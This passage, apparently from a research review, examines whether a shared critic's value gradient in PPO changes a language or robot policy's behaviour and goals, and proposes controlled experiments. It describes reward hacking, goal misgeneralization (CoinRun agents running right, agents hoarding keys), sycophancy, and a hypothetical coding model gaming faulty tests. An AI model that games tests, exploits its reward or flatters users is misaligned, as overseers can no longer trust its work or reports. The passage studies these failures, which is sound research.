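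The value gradients reaching the backbone may also differ in size between robot commands and long written answers. OpenVLA's critic makes one prediction per command, and each command is only a few tokens long, while a language model's critic normally makes a prediction at every token of a response. Value gradients from nearby tokens tend to point the same way, so they may add up more than the policy gradients do. This would make sharing riskier for long responses, but nobody seems to have measured the sizes of the value and policy gradients in both settings.

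The number of passes over each batch matters for a similar reason, since every extra pass applies the value loss again. Liu and colleagues used one pass. They found that more passes took longer without increasing the reward, and they reported no damage. The extra passes also repeated the policy updates, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of the value loss alone.

Easy tasks could hide a difference between designs. If both versions of OpenVLA learn to complete nearly all their tasks, their final rewards will be similar even if interference has degraded one backbone more than the other. Santacroce and colleagues compared open-ended answers, which leave more room for differences in quality. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require a harder robot task.

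Tuning may matter as much as any of these factors. Santacroce and colleagues needed several attempts to find workable settings for their shared model. When Chen and colleagues added adapters to π0's vision-language model in *π_RL*, training matched the frozen version only after they cut the learning rate to a fifth and halved the number of updates. A researcher who had tried only the first settings could have blamed the design. Separate critics are also easier to tune, because the critic can have its own learning rate, as in *S3AC*. A comparison would include this advantage if it used each design's best settings, but not if it used one common learning rate.

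Together, the results suggest that full sharing can work in a large pretrained model, but that it works over a narrower range of settings. This is an inference from experiments that differ in many ways, and none of them isolates the effect of the value gradient on the policy's backbone.

### An experiment that would isolate the shared weights

Setups with shared and separate critics differ in both the source of the advantages and the weights that the value loss can update. A better experiment would vary these two factors independently, using the same pretrained language model in all four conditions.

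| Source of the advantages | Value gradient blocked | Value gradient enters the policy's backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Separate critic | Policy protected from the value loss | Policy exposed to the value loss |
| Policy's own value head | Stop-gradient | Full sharing |

In the top row, the policy has a value head whose predictions are never used. In both conditions, the advantages come from a separate critic trained in the same way. If the exposed policy earns less reward than the protected one, the value gradient has harmed it through the shared weights, and if it earns more, the gradient has helped it.

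The bottom row also includes the gradient's effect on the critic's accuracy. Suppose that letting the value gradient through lowers the score from 50 to 48 in the top row, where the advantages come from elsewhere, but raises it from 47 to 49 in the bottom row, where the policy relies on its own value head. The score rises in the bottom row because the head's predictions improve enough to outweigh the harm to the policy. A conventional comparison between full sharing (49) and a separate critic (50) would show only a 1-point gap and neither of the 2-point effects.

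In all four conditions, the policy and critic should start from the same model weights, and the critic should have an identical new head. The researchers could train this head on responses from the initial policy while the backbone stays frozen, then copy it into each condition. They should clip the policy and value gradients separately and keep separate Adam averages for them, so that a large value gradient can't shorten the policy's step. They could measure the effect of that coupling in ordinary training with one further run that uses a single optimizer.

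A fifth condition could test whether the content of the value targets matters. It would resemble the exposed policy in the top row, except that the value head would learn from returns shuffled between responses. The backbone would still receive a value gradient, but without useful information about which responses succeed. If real and shuffled returns did equal harm, the problem would be general disturbance of the weights. If only real returns did harm, the cause would more likely be specific to predicting value. The sizes of the gradients would also need to be compared, because a critic can't fit shuffled returns as well, and its larger errors could produce larger gradients.

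Researchers should compare rewards at the same KL divergence from the starting model and measure the critics' accuracy by restarting generation from intermediate points. Repeating the experiment with full training and with adapters, and with short and long responses, would test two of the main guesses about why the published results differ.

The number of runs also matters. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, a comparison needs about 16 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference at the 5% significance level. The four main conditions would need 64 runs, fewer than the 96 language-model runs in Wei and colleagues' comparison of PPO and GRPO.

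## Whether critic training changes the behaviours and goals the policy learns

Almost all comparisons of shared and separate critics measure the policy's reward or success rate. Two policies with the same score can still behave differently, and a difference that doesn't lower reward during training may matter once people use the model.

| Claim about training with the value gradient | Evidence it would need | Closest evidence so far |
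|---|---|---|
| The policy scores lower | Less reward with the gradient than without it | Comparisons of shared and separate critics, with mixed results |
| The policy behaves differently at equal reward | Equal scores but, for example, more flattery or more false statements | An extra head in a robot model that damaged some abilities and spared others |
| The policy pursues a different goal in new situations | Competent behaviour aimed at something other than the training reward | A game-playing agent, with no separate-critic version for comparison |

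The robot model comes from *Wiring Matters*, where an extra head's gradient lowered average success but left the object tasks at 100%, so testing only those tasks would have missed the harm. The object tasks need little language because the robot only has to recognize one distinctive object and reach it.

A low score in a new situation doesn't by itself show that a policy has a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) uses the term goal misgeneralization for an agent that keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the training reward. An agent that gets stuck and an agent that heads efficiently for the wrong place both score badly, but only the second has misgeneralized its goal. The Procgen scores on new levels don't distinguish between the two.

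Changing how a policy is updated can change its behaviour even when the reward function stays the same. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) used a gradient penalty that steers language model training towards flatter regions of the objective. The penalty reduced reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward. The policies relied less on answer format in mathematics and did not learn to fool a model that graded their answers. A value gradient also alters the updates without changing the reward function, so it could plausibly affect behaviour, but the direction of any effect cannot be inferred from this result.

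### The argument for an effect on goals

The case that a shared critic could change a policy's goals has four premises:

1. The value loss changes the backbone so that its hidden states better predict reward.
2. The policy head reads the same hidden states, so the policy can use whatever the value loss has added.
3. Policy training strengthens the policy's reliance on features that predict reward.
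4. Some of those features reflect the critic's mistakes, such as treating something that merely accompanies success as a cause of it.

If all four conditions hold, the policy may come to follow the critic's value estimates, including their errors. The difference would show up in situations where success occurs without the features that usually accompany it, or where those features occur without success.

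The first premise is likely true wherever the pretrained features leave room for better predictions, and the second is true of any shared backbone. The third is the weakest. The policy gradient strengthens a feature's influence when the feature helps distinguish good actions from bad ones, and a feature can predict reward without doing that. In the Ninja example, the background colour predicted the return but had no bearing on the best move. A policy might pick up such a feature by accident, but training on reward does not consistently reinforce it.

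One version of the argument, found in online discussions of AI alignment, involves a critic that overvalues blue diamonds. Training then favours actions that obtain blue diamonds, and a capable policy that later finds a bucket of blue paint might start painting diamonds blue. The reply is that a policy learns only from situations it has reached, so if it never painted a diamond in training, no update favoured painting one. The policy also doesn't choose its actions by running an internal copy of the critic and picking the action that scores highest.

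Much of this dispute depends on the algorithm. In TD3, the actor's update follows the gradient of the critic's predicted value, so it carries detailed information about what would raise that prediction. PPO's policy update treats the critic's prediction as a fixed number. The value loss also trains a shared backbone, but to predict returns rather than to choose actions that the critic rates highly. A PPO critic that overvalued blue diamonds could still mislead the policy through the advantages, even if it were a separate network.

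### How training one head changes another head's outputs

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derived a formula for how training one output head changes the outputs of another through a shared backbone. Applied to a linear value head with weights $w$, it says that one update on a text $x$ changes the token scores for another text $x'$ by about

$$\Delta z(x') \approx -\eta\, e\, W\, K(x', x)\, w.$$

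Here $\eta$ is the step size, $e$ is the value error on $x$, and $W$ contains the policy head's output vectors. The matrix $K(x', x)$ describes how much a weight change that moves the hidden state for $x$ also moves the one for $x'$. In the earlier two-token example, $x$ and $x'$ were the same text and $K$ was the identity matrix, and the formula gives the same 0.5 rise in the second token's score.

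Value errors on training prompts can therefore change behaviour on unrelated prompts. But the formula has no term that favours tokens leading to states the critic rates highly. Which tokens become more likely depends on how their output vectors align with the direction the hidden state moves.

Li, Ying and colleagues studied subliminal learning, in which a student network picks up a teacher's abilities from outputs that seem unrelated to them. They trained a teacher to classify handwritten digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's extra outputs on synthetic inputs. The student never saw a digit or a label in training, but it classified 75% of digits correctly, compared with 8% without this training. Accuracy stayed at 8% when they froze the backbone and trained only the extra head, but reached 73% when they froze both heads and trained only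 the backbone.

A value head has one output, the least favourable case for this kind of transfer. The student's accuracy rose sharply as the number of extra outputs increased from 1 to 10. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which three extra outputs were enough for more than 50% accuracy.

Li and colleagues found a similar limit in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their teacher had a hidden preference for cats, and the student had to match the teacher's hidden states at randomly chosen coordinates. A student that matched one coordinate named the cat as its favourite animal about 6% of the time, versus about 3% for the ordinary model. With two to five coordinates, the rate was 50–63%.

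Applying these results to critics is an inference, and the experiments favoured transfer more than critic training does. The teacher's outputs reflected what the teacher had learned, and the student shared its starting weights. A value head learns from observed returns, which don't reflect what another network has learned in this way. The experiments make it more plausible that one head's loss can change behaviour that the loss doesn't measure. They don't show that a policy would adopt the critic's errors as goals.

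### Why value features may make no difference

A hidden state can contain information that the policy ignores. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta built from the same base weights with different later training. Llama-3.3 was about ten times less likely to agree with a user's mistaken claims. The internal components associated with detecting the mistake hardly changed, and the effect of removing their signal grew from 10.5 to 27 percentage points. The later training had mostly changed how the model used information it already had. Finding value information in a policy's hidden states is therefore weak evidence about how the policy will behave.

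Developers also usually delete the value head before deployment, so the finished policy cannot use it. Even during training, the agent doesn't use the value estimate to choose its actions, as jbkjr and Langosco (2021) point out in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. But this objection only rules out a policy that uses the critic's predictions directly, because deleting the head doesn't undo its past effects on the backbone.

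A more serious objection is that policies may develop value features without any value loss. The regression in POISE recovered usable value information from ordinary hidden states. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) traced such information to less than 1% of the coordinates in a layer, which they call value neurons, and found these neurons in several model families, including Llama, Phi and Qwen.

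Another experiment tested whether a policy depends on these neurons by setting the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero. It used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The table shows how zeroing these neurons in layer 2 affected accuracy on several benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
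| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Zeroing the same number of random neurons in that layer left MATH500 accuracy at 77.0%. The policy may therefore already rely on value information when it reasons. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, partly because the selected neurons may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations. Zeroing such coordinates could damage reasoning regardless of what they represent.

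Their theoretical motivation is weaker than the experiment. An ideal policy in a common entropy-regularized setting satisfies

$$\log \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\tau},$$

where $\tau$ sets how random the policy is. The formula shows that a good policy's token probabilities reflect advantages. They do not reveal $V^*$ itself, because adding the same amount to the value of every action leaves the probabilities unchanged. A policy could be perfect without representing how likely it is to succeed.

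Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, give another reason to expect a policy trained without a value loss to receive value information. Attention connects each token to earlier hidden states, so the policy gradient at a late token also flows back to earlier positions. They argue that these backward signals approximate the gradient of the value function, which is how expected reward would change if the earlier state changed. The match is exact only under idealized assumptions, and for real transformers the error depends partly on the policy's entropy. If the approximation is good, a critic-free policy receives some of the training signal that a critic would supply.

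One theoretical result predicts that sharing weights protects against reward hacking. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to translate planning problems into a formal language that a solver can process. A model can cheat at this task by writing an easier problem than the one in the prompt. About 95% of the weights serve three roles: writing the translation, repairing it, and predicting through a scalar head whether the solver will succeed. Zhang and colleagues argue that weight changes that help the model cheat in translation would usually disturb the other two roles. In their mathematical model, the largest short-term gain from cheating grows with the square root of the number of weights that can change freely for translation. Reducing that number from all the weights to 5% of them shrinks the gain by a factor of about 4.5.

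This theorem considers only changes that leave the other roles' behaviour as it was, but in real training the scalar head can change along with the writer. Its score is also part of the writer's reward, so the writer can be rewarded for exploiting it. The complete system solved 70.8% of problems, with 66.3% both solved and faithful to the original task, but those figures alone are not enough to tell whether sharing helped.

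### The CoinRun policy and its critic

CoinRun, another Procgen game, gives the clearest view of what a policy and its critic each learn. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so an agent could succeed by looking for the coin, looking for the wall or running right. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

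To see what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues collected its predictions for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The predicted value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The policy ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. If it had been seeking the states its critic rated highest, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, because in a typical episode the critic's prediction peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. They conclude that the policy had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall.

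According to the paper's appendix, the policy and critic were both feedforward networks on top of one shared residual convolutional network. The appendix mentions no stop-gradient, so the value loss presumably trained the shared network too. A shared backbone therefore does not force a policy to pursue the outcomes its critic rates highly, which is evidence against the strongest form of the argument.

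A weaker form of the claim remains possible, because Langosco and colleagues did not repeat the test with separate networks. Sharing a network may have made the policy and critic more alike. Both ignored the coin, as expected if they relied on the same features. But two separate networks might also have ignored it, since the coin and the wall always appeared together in training.

The mismatch also has a simple explanation. Running right was a good choice almost everywhere in training, while the expected return depended on how close the agent was to finishing safely. The policy never needed to locate the wall and was not trained on anything beyond it. Calling the critic's highest-rated state a goal is also imprecise, since a critic makes predictions and does not choose actions.

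These results can be hard to interpret, as an earlier study of such an agent's internals shows. jbkjr and Langosco estimated how much each part of an image contributed to the predicted value. The coin appeared to contribute in ordinary levels but generally did not in the modified ones. Jacob Hilton commented on their post that the network had been trained on a slightly different version of the game, so more had changed than the coin's position. Hilton added that the weaker response could mean either that the lower layers no longer detected the coin well or that the upper layers gave it less weight.

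### Confusing means with ends

Another of Langosco and colleagues' games is closer to the worry about value features. The agent collects keys to open chests, and earns reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, even though it could use only half of them. Keys had high value in training but earned no reward, and the policy behaved as if they were worth collecting for their own sake.

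Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analysed what happens when a reward function contains this confusion. Let $r$ be the true reward for each state and $V_*$ the state's value under the best policy. A mistaken reward $\hat r$ conflates the two to a degree $\beta$ if, after rescaling and shifting,

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta V_*.$$

Their main example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. From there it can reach an instrumental state with reward −1, which leads to a terminal goal with a large reward and then back to the common state. Suppose the large reward is 20 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds 1% of the time. A cycle then takes 102 steps on average. Suppose also that the mistaken reward gives the instrumental state 1 instead of −1 and is otherwise correct.

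| Policy | Average true reward per step | Average mistaken reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep moving through the cycle | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stay in the instrumental state | −1 | 1 |

An agent that maximizes the mistaken reward stays in the instrumental state forever, which is the worst possible outcome under the true reward. With these numbers, conflation of about 6% is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that any degree of conflation, however small, causes this failure if the terminal reward is large enough and the terminal goal is hard enough to reach again.

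They also show how the confusion can arise when a reward model learns from human choices. People tend to prefer situations likely to lead to good results later, but the standard method assumes that their choices reflect only the reward already received. If people compare single steps, the method recovers the value function instead of the reward. Marklund and colleagues point to an agent that played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward. It stayed at the top of a ladder on the way to a key and never got the key.

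The paper is about reward functions, so applying it to a value head on a shared backbone is an inference. PPO's ordinary use of a critic doesn't create the same incentive, because the advantage depends on the change in value from one state to the next. With $\gamma = 1$, an agent that stays in the same state gains $V(s) - V(s) = 0$, however valuable that state is, and still receives the penalty of 1 at every step.

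Shared weights could cause the confusion only if they led the policy to treat signs of future success as goals. Reward would discourage this whenever it lowered the training score, so the habit could persist only if the signs and success always went together in training. Suppose a coding model earns reward for correct programs, and passing its own tests is a reliable sign that a program is correct. The value loss would strengthen the backbone's representation of passing tests. In a later task with faulty tests, the model might try to pass them even if that made the program incorrect. But plain policy training could teach the same habit, just as it could have taught the game agent to hoard keys, so observing the habit in one model would not show that the critic caused it.

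### The comparison nobody has published

No published experiment appears to have trained matched language models with and without the value gradient and compared their honesty, sycophancy, reward hacking or goals in unfamiliar situations. The gradient's effect on a model's goal, and on its behaviour at equal reward, is therefore untested.

The closest results come from robotics. *WCM* (Fei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for OpenVLA-OFT after training with GRPO, which has no critic, and with PPO. It uses the PPO implementation from RLinf, the framework in which Zang and colleagues had adopted a shared critic.

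| Method | Familiar conditions | New visual conditions | New semantic conditions | New execution conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 94.1% | 84.7% | 45.5% | 44.7% |
| PPO | 97.7% | 92.1% | 64.8% | 73.6% |

GRPO and PPO were within 4 points in familiar conditions, but PPO did much better in all three kinds of new condition. If value gradients badly damaged generalization, we would expect PPO to do worse there. But the two methods also compute advantages differently, which changes the data the policy collects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the value gradient. It also measures only whether the robot succeeded at the task, not what it was trying to do when it failed.

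### A test of learned goals

Two of the four conditions in the experiment proposed earlier suit this question. In both, a separate critic supplies the advantages, and the policy has a value head whose predictions are unused. The value head's gradient reaches the backbone of the exposed policy but not the protected one.

Researchers could test directly whether a policy picks up a critic's errors by introducing one deliberately. They could choose a harmless phrase, such as "in other words", and add 0.5 to the unused head's target for every response that contains it. The separate critic would still learn from the true returns, so neither the reward nor the advantages would favour the phrase. If the exposed policy then wrote the phrase more often than the protected one, the shared weights would have to be the cause.

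The test needs more than one phrase because, under the formula for $\Delta z$, a planted error can raise or lower a phrase's probability. For each of 20 phrases, the researchers could train one exposed policy with a bonus for the phrase and another with an equal penalty. If the direction of the effect is arbitrary, the policy trained with the bonus should use the phrase more often in about half of the 20 pairs, and the probability that it does so in 15 or more is about 2%.

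| Result across the 20 pairs | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The policy with the bonus uses the phrase more often in 15 or more pairs | Policies tend to follow what a shared value head overrates |
| Clear differences, about equally often in each direction | The value gradient changes the policy, but not towards what the head overrates |
| Differences no larger than with the gradient blocked | Any effect is too small to detect in this model |

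A second set of runs would keep the value targets unchanged and measure behaviours that people care about. The starting model should have had no earlier reinforcement learning, since habits from that training could hide the effect. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a study of reward hacking, used Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for this reason, and compared all methods with the same training budget and optimizer settings.

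For sycophancy, the training prompts could be questions in which the user also offers an opinion. The reward would depend only on whether the answer is correct, but the user's opinion would nearly always be right, so a policy could succeed either by working out the answer or by agreeing with the user. The definition of sycophancy in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) would work here. It covers only prompts in which the user's stance is false, and it excludes errors that the model makes even when the user offers no opinion.

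The researchers should try several shares of training prompts with a wrong user opinion, between 0 and a few percent. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made agents far more likely to pursue it. A similar share of wrong opinions might teach both policies to ignore the user's view, and having none might teach both to rely on it. Either outcome could hide an effect of the value gradient.

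They would also have to show that a policy with a low test score is pursuing the wrong goal, not just failing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this in small games by confirming that the agent still performs well where the true and substitute goals agree, and by measuring its success at the substitute goal, a measure not used in training. Here, a policy pursuing the substitute goal should still answer correctly when the user is right, and its wrong answers should match the user's opinion more often than other plausible errors.

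Researchers should compare the exposed and protected policies at equal reward and equal KL divergence from the starting model. A single matched checkpoint could be unrepresentative, so they should plot sycophancy against both quantities throughout training. They should also measure the divergence on the test prompts, because a value gradient might change the policy most on prompts where reward never corrects the change. As in the earlier design, each condition would need about 16 runs.

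Probes could then show whether the value gradient added information to the hidden states. A probe is a small model that predicts something from hidden states, here the chance of success or whether the user sounds confident. The researchers should fit the probes on training prompts and test them on new ones. If the probes are equally accurate on both policies, the value gradient probably did not add much value information, and any difference in behaviour needs another explanation.

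Interventions would show whether the policy uses what the probes find. Because the value head is linear, its weight vector gives a direction in the hidden state along which predicted value rises. The researchers could shift hidden states along that direction, measure how often the policy switches to the user's answer, and repeat the test with random directions of the same length. They could also remove that direction from the hidden states. If this eliminated the exposed policy's extra sycophancy without reducing its accuracy on neutral questions, it would be good evidence that the policy was acting on features the value loss had strengthened.
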